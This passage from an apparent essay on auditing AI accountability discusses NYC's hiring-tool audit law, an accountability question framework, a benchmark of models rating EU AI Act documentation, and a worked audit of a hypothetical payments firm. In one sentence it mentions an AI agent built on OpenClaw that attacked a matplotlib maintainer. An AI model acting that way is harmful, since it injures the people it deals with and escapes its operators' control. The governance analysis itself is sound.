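These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and the employer decides whether any of these applies. Two employers could rent the same model and use it on the same applicants, and the law might cover only the one that gave the score more weight. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible explanations for a missing document. For example, the employer might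 not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't apply, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have sent its notices by email. Some of these are legal and others are not, and nobody outside the company can tell which is true.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law doesn't require any particular ratio, but employers had a motive to withhold a bad one because it could help someone sue them for discrimination, which could cost far more than the city's fine. A team led by Gerchick (2025) looked again in November 2024 and found 44 reports, with audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune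 500 companies.

The state comptroller then audited the city department that enforces the law and called its enforcement "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had a workbook for such reviews but hadn't used it. The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

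Local Law 144 failed to hold employers accountable, but the comptroller's audit was a fairly good test of an organization. The auditors repeated the department's own work and made calls that the department didn't know were tests. Both methods produced numbers that were hard to dismiss, and neither required anyone to run a hiring model.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The city hasn't fully solved the problem in its own offices, though. Another state audit found that it relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used, according to City & State New York (2026).

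### Twenty questions about who could answer

In New York, there were at least employers to write to. Nguyen and colleagues developed 20 questions for finding out whether anyone is in a position to answer. They drew the questions from 15 papers and from 27 interviews they had conducted with engineers, lawyers and researchers for a broader project. The 20 conditions behind the questions fall into nine categories, such as gaps in regulation and the shifting of blame.

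Some of the questions would suit Alder well, such as whether the person who is formally responsible has the authority to intervene, and whether the arrangements will survive when the system changes or passes to new staff. The interviews also revealed that people who build AI systems are often unaware of the standards they are supposed to follow, a problem that none of the 15 papers had mentioned and that an auditor who read only the standards would miss.

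Nguyen and colleagues applied the questions to OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The other three were undue deference to the AI, talk of AI as too complex to govern, and commercial pressure. They recorded these as "not detected" rather than absent because their only sources were the software's documentation, the maintainer's account and a security analysis.

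The result of 17 out of 20 should not be treated as a grade. Several questions have the same answer for practically every AI system, such as whether it is a legal person and whether it can experience consequences. Alder's agent would fail those too, even though the people around it can answer perfectly well. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that OpenClaw was an extreme choice, and nobody will know how well the questions separate accountable organizations from unaccountable ones until someone applies them to a well-run bank or hospital. The questions also don't distinguish between forums, so an auditor of Alder would have to add some about who can investigate the company and what that body can do to it.

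### Having a model read the documents

By some estimates, assessing one system under the EU AI Act can take two and a half days and cost €7,500. Language models could do much of the reading of an organization's documents, and *AIReg-Bench* measures how closely their judgments match those of people with legal training.

The researchers had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring. Each excerpt concerned one article of the Act, such as the one on human oversight, and about two-thirds were meant to describe a violation. Three legal experts rated every excerpt from 1 to 5 for the probability that the system complied. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651. One expert gave a credit-scoring excerpt a 1, while the other two each gave it a 5.

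Ten models rated the same excerpts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert on all but seven. Its weighted kappa, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.863. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because a median smooths out the quirks of individual experts. Some models were too generous. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54 percent of the excerpts higher than the median expert did and 2 percent lower. All of these models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

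High agreement is evidence that a model can read a compliance document much as a lawyer would, but not that the document is true. The systems in *AIReg-Bench* don't exist, so nobody could have visited the company to check. If Birch's documentation stated that a manager could stop any payment, the experts and the model would probably both give it a 5. A better use for such a model would be to list every statement in Alder's files that an auditor should check in person.

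### An audit of Alder

Suppose an outside auditor has two weeks to find out whether Alder is accountable for its large payments. The auditor first picks 100 payments above $10,000 at random from a list supplied by the bank rather than from Alder's approval log, because a payment that bypassed approval might not be in the log. For each payment, the auditor looks for a named person who approved it beforehand and had the authority to do so that day. The auditor also checks whether a person or the agent has split any large claims into smaller payments.

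Suppose all 100 payments have a proper approval. As with the clinic's first 100 prescriptions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the chance of drawing 100 good payments is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If Alder makes 5,000 large payments a year, as many as 150 could lack an approval. One failure among the 100 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7 percent.

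The calculation assumes the sample is random. If Alder had picked the files, the result would be worth very little. Failures can also cluster, and a sample of 100 could easily miss a single weekend when the approval software was down.

A name in the log doesn't show that the person could have refused. Alder should have records of some refusals, and the bank's records will show whether the money stayed in the account. If Alder refused none of 5,000 requests, that would be a bad sign, though its customers might just be unusually honest. The auditor can ask the manager to refuse a test payment and then check the account. The auditor can also ask her in private what would happen if she held up 50 payments in a week.

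The auditor then runs a drill with the board's permission, but without telling the claims department. The auditor submits a forged claim for $14,000, payable to an account that Alder controls. If the manager approves it, the auditor waits to see whether anyone else notices, then asks Alder to explain the payment as it would to a regulator. The auditor may learn more from the explanation than from the mistake. A firm that can establish within two days who approved the claim, what she saw and why she believed it is much more accountable than one that sends a copy of its AI policy.

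One drill is weak evidence. Even if Alder caught 20 forgeries out of 20, it could still be missing up to about 14 percent of similar ones. Staff should know that drills happen, but not when. If the manager misses a forgery, the auditor should look at her workload before anyone disciplines her, or the audit could make her a scapegoat.

Finally, the auditor follows a past mistake from start to finish, preferably one taken from a customer's complaint rather than suggested by Alder. The auditor finds out who discovered the error, who had to explain it and to whom, whether the customer got the money, and whether Alder changed anything afterwards. Bovens's definition requires only that consequences be possible, so one forgiven error proves little. But ten errors that nobody was questioned about would suggest that Alder's forums rarely hold anyone accountable in practice.

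At Birch, the audit would probably take only a morning, because every approval traces back to the same script. Birch might also refuse to let the auditor in, and no regulator could force it to comply.

### Paper compliance

A company that knows what auditors look for can produce it without changing much else. Participants at the workshop on accountable software worried about this "symbolic compliance". Albiston and colleagues add that regulators need better tools for detecting it, and that smaller companies often ignore the requirements because they can't afford compliance tools. They recommend tamper-evident records, which at least make it harder to alter the evidence later. Records that people create for other reasons, such as bank statements and ordinary emails, also help because few companies would think to fake them.

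Who chooses and pays an auditor also affects how truthfully the auditor reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Alder's regulator could likewise assign an auditor at random and bill Alder for the work.

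New York could make its law easier to check by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses a hiring tool that the law covers. A missing statement would then be a violation in itself. If a named senior manager had to sign the statement, as senior managers at British banks sign statements of their responsibilities, the city would also know whom to question about a false one. Employers would complain about the paperwork, with some justification.

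An organization can be checked too much. Bovens and 't Hart warn of accountability overload, in which forums make heavy and contradictory demands. They cite research on officials who got better at satisfying their examiners without getting better at their jobs. Some officials joked that they spent half their time explaining what they intended to do and the other half explaining why they hadn't done it. At Alder, the claims manager would have to fit interviews with the auditor around reading claims.
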